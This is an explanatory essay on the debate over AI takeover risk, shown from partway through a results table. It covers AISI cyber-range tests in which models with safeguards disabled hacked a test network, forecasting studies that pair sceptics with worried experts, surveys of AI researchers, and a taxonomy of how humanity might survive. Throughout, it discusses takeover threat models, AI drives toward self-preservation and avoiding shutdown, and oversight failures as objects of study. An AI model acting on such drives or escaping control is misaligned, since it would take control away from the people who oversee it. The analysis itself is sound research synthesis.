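| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models worked without human help and did original security research, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier test networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

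AI's hacking ability had outrun AISI's expectations before. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate was down to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8-fold a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growing about 5.9-fold.

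The Zero Energy tests were still easier than attacking a well-defended organisation, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main reasons. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but nobody to respond to an attack. The network was small, lacked the cloud services that most organisations use, and had some of its usual protections turned off. A set-up mistake also gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. But a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved the results, so the tests don't set an upper limit on what the models can do.

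The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the results seriously, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The results most strongly support the early part of Cotra's path, which takes place on a company's computers. They don't show that a model could stay hidden there for months, because the task had one narrow goal and no human defenders to hide from.

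Tests on computer networks show little about whether an AI system could control the physical world. A system can copy a successful program thousands of times in minutes, but it can't copy a tank or a trained crew. A failed attack on a test network uses little more than computing time, while a failed attempt to seize a base would alert its guards. People can also disconnect a machine, guard a building or operate equipment by hand. A system that broke into a factory's computers would still need workers to bring in materials and make repairs.

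Hacking can do physical damage. A month before the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) reported a warning that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But switching off a power grid is much easier than keeping one running, and a blackout wouldn't give an AI system control of the country. It would also shut down the data centres running the system once their backup generators ran out of fuel.

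## Do the two sides disagree about concepts or about forecasts?

The two sides disagree mainly about forecasts, and not only forecasts about scaling. In the closest study of the dispute, sceptics and worried experts gave almost the same chance of very powerful AI this century, but their estimates of the chance that it would destroy humanity differed more than 150-fold. Many AI researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI but still expect advanced AI to behave dangerously. The two sides also disagree about concepts, especially about whether a future AI would be a tool or something with its own goals, but this is partly a disagreement about forecasts too, because nobody has built such systems yet.

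### A project that paired sceptics with worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work on the question for eight weeks. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, give these median forecasts:

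| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI surpasses humans mentally in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

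The third row shows that these sceptics' doubts didn't depend on AI progress stalling. They were also familiar with the arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried expert, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four forecasts that explain much of the gap between the two sides: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. These correspond closely to the four links in a takeover argument, and only the first is about AI capability.

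The 0.12% is an estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the project defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It doesn't cover a takeover that left people alive and the economy running. The question about the main force shaping the future is closer to a question about takeover. The sceptics also expected that force to change, but four centuries later than the worried experts did. The change might happen with people's consent, in which case it wouldn't be a takeover.

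The two groups nearly agreed about the danger from AI over the next 1,000 years. This was partly because the question covered more outcomes, including misuse of AI and a severe fall in human well-being. It was also because the worried experts expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period.

#### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain discovery has a 20% chance. The discovery would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 1%. At least half of the people in each group had a question about as informative as the one in this example.

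One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, so a few more years of successful scaling would probably not have settled the disagreement.

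Part of the disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from what happened to large animals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was roughly such a demonstration, though not of self-preservation.

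The project chose people because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. The forecasts predate the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). People on the worried side also disagree with each other. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat.

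### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found two outlooks among people who work on AI. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were safety researchers. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

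All of these beliefs are at least partly predictions, even though the divide looks conceptual. A future AI could turn out to be easy or hard to switch off, whatever people call it. The beliefs that correlated most strongly defined the two outlooks, but the belief that existing methods can produce AGI was not one of them.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. | 77% |
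| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. | 51% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. | 37% |
| We can always switch AI off if it behaves badly. | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI. | 27% |

At least 24% of respondents expected these drives without agreeing that existing methods could produce AGI. These respondents did not treat doubt about scaling as a reason to dismiss the danger.

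Few respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety well. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, and 63% had at most heard the name. The share who had at most heard the name was 58% for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with these ideas than from rejecting them. The survey supports this only weakly. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The influence could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

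Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, three warning about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but participants in the forecasting project had far longer and their opinions converged hardly any more. The survey's response rate was about 10%, so its percentages may not represent AI researchers in general.

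### What researchers think about scaling

The most quoted survey on scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents thought adding more computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The survey had 475 participants, 67% of whom were academics, according to The Decoder. It accompanied the work of an expert panel that met between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

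The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% chose embodied AI, for example. We also don't know what people meant by current models. Someone thinking only of pretraining could have answered "unlikely" without doubting what reinforcement learning and agents later achieved.

The panel's report, AAAI (2025), shows that scepticism about scaling and concern about takeover can go together. Its chapter on ethics and safety, co-chaired by Stuart Russell, states the classical takeover argument, which doesn't depend on scaling, and quotes Alan Turing's expectation that machines would take control. The chapter on embodied AI says that a system can't learn to act in the world from text or video alone, which is an objection to scaling those kinds of data. But it also says there is no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied machines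 that match or surpass people.

In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call scaling "arguably the central disagreement". They sort experts into three camps:

- **Scaling maximalists** expect current methods, with modest improvements and more compute, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- **Paradigm-shift advocates** think something new is necessary. Some expect targeted improvements to bring AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while others expect it to take until the 2050s or later.
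- **Economic sceptics** may accept an early date for AGI but expect it to change the economy slowly, with the transformation coming in the 2040s or later.

The review focuses on scaling because its subject is when AGI will arrive. A review of why people do or don't expect a takeover would have to give at least as much space to goals and correction. Human researchers directed and checked this review's first draft, but language models wrote most of it, so the phrase "central disagreement" is weaker evidence than the studies the review cites.

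The review also describes a stronger form of the scaling objection, in which current systems may be unable either to reach AGI or to invent the methods needed to reach it. If so, and if the current approach stalls, people would have to make the breakthrough themselves because AI-driven research couldn't. Sarma and colleagues would test the dispute by seeing whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle tasks unlike any they were trained on, not just score higher on familiar kinds of test.

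#### Forecasts that events have overtaken

All of these surveys took place before the large advances of 2026. The forecasting project dates from 2023, the AAAI survey from 2024–25, and Field's from early 2025 or earlier. RAND's review is more recent, but it predates the Hugging Face attack and the proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

Sarma and colleagues report that in November 2025, a quarter of a panel of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. AI solved one only ten months later. A solution by 2040 was 2.7 times as likely on the first estimate as on the second (81/30), so this is evidence for the optimists about AI progress, though one event isn't enough to tell whose forecasts are generally better.

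Both sides also underestimated near-term AI progress in a forecasting tournament held before the 22-person project, according to a 2025 follow-up described in You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved.

Forecasts of AGI have moved earlier too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, though by a definition of AGI easier to meet than many others. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. These changes weaken the scaling objection, but past experts often put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. A forecaster who was wrong about the speed of progress may also still be right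 about what goals AI systems will have.

### Four ways humanity could survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to separate these forecasts. Instead of asking how AI might destroy humanity, they ask how humanity might survive, and they find four main answers:

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can work out how to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. | AI has improved quickly, and it may help improve itself. |
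| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would lead to such AI. | Anyone who keeps going could gain an advantage over the rest. |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems exist, but destroying humanity doesn't serve their goals. | AI and people may compete for resources and control. |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity. | Even small risks add up over a long time. |

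The claim that AI will hit a technical plateau is much stronger than the claim that scaling will stall. Cappelen and colleagues are thinking about the next few thousand years, so a plateau would have to block every method of building dangerous AI, including ones nobody has thought of. A shortage of text or a flaw in language models might delay dangerous AI by decades without blocking every other method. The plateau would also have to occur well below superintelligence, because millions of systems at roughly human level, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous through their numbers.

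#### How much a plateau changes the risk

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure:

P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Here *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each assuming the earlier ones have failed. The table starts with five sets of estimates from the paper. The last two columns change only *t*.

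| Estimates for *t*, *c*, *a*, *o* | Chance of destruction | If *t* is 0% | If *t* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 24.0% | 2.4% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 5.0% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 7.3% |

The people in the last three rows already think a plateau is unlikely, so further success in scaling should barely change their estimates. Strong evidence of a lasting plateau would change them a great deal. Even if everyone agreed there would be no technical plateau, the estimates would still range from 0.1% to 72.9%, because they would still disagree about bans, goals and oversight.

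Cappelen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue against complacency. If you think there is an 80% chance that a plateau of either kind will save humanity, you would also have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work without a plateau to keep the risk below 5%, because 20% × 25% is 5%.

#### What the taxonomy leaves out

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list omits ways to survive, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. The list could miss a reason, but that probably wouldn't change the estimate much.

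They accepted one of Dung's suggestions as a fifth story, in which well-behaved AI systems restrain the others. Suppose each AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. With a single dominant system, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. With many independent systems, about half would be aligned, and the aligned ones might bargain for about half of the world's resources on humanity's behalf. That is safer than relying on one system, unless the systems fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones are stronger, or the misaligned ones can easily kill everyone regardless.

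The numbers also don't measure takeover as defined here. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction. They don't count AI systems holding political power while leaving people largely free in their personal lives, which would be a takeover if people hadn't agreed to it and couldn't reverse it. Applying the same method to takeover should therefore give a higher figure.

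Critics such as Steckler and Lee are hard to place in the taxonomy because they argue that a very intelligent system would still lack weapons, robots or cooperative people. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" AI by its ability to threaten humanity's survival, which requires both intelligence and the means to use it. Under that definition, a lasting shortage of robots could count as a technical plateau even if AI excelled at everything else.

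### What each position depends on

In this table, a stall means that more data, more compute and larger models stop producing more capable systems.

| Position | If scaling stalls | If scaling continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Arguments for takeover** | | |
| Omohundro and Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares | The danger waits for another method. | The danger comes sooner, but the claims about goals still need support. |
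| Carlsmith | His first premise needs another method or more time. | His first premise becomes much more likely, and the later ones decide the result. |
| Cotra; Ngo and colleagues | Their accounts describe systems that nobody is about to build. | Such systems may arrive, and the open question is whether training makes them deceptive. |
| *AI 2027* | Its forecast fails, unless AI already does most AI research by then. | Its early steps remain plausible, but its worst ending also needs misalignment and a poor response. |
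| **Critiques** | | |
| Bennett on the limits of scale | The forecast looks right. | The forecast looks wrong, at least for the abilities that models gain. |
| Mueller on general intelligence; van Rooij and colleagues | Their conclusions look more plausible, though a stall wouldn't prove them. | AI may still not be general or human-like, but that offers less protection. |
| Müller and Cannon; Thorstad; Gallow | Their objections stand but matter less in practice. | Their objections stand, and tests of more capable models become more important. |
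| Lee and Steckler on the means to seize power | The obstacles last longer. | The obstacles remain at first, but AI may find ways round them or people may remove them. |
| Narayanan and Kapoor on keeping control | Today's kinds of safeguard have less to cope with. | Safeguards have to improve as fast as the systems they restrain. |

Several critics make arguments that don't require scaling to stall. Müller and Cannon grant that superintelligent AI is realistic, and Lee grants that AI may one day outdo people at nearly all mental work. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, for economic scepticism, which is compatible with rapid technical progress. If models keep improving, that won't refute these critics, but they will have to show that their reasons for optimism hold for more capable systems.

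Yann LeCun's views show that doubts about scaling and doubts about takeover are separate positions. He thinks current language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan. Yet he has proposed a different design, and said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. Field cites him as putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at practically zero. If LeCun is right that another design will work, a stall in language models won't keep humanity safe for long. His optimism would then have to depend on the goals of the new systems or on people's ability to control them.
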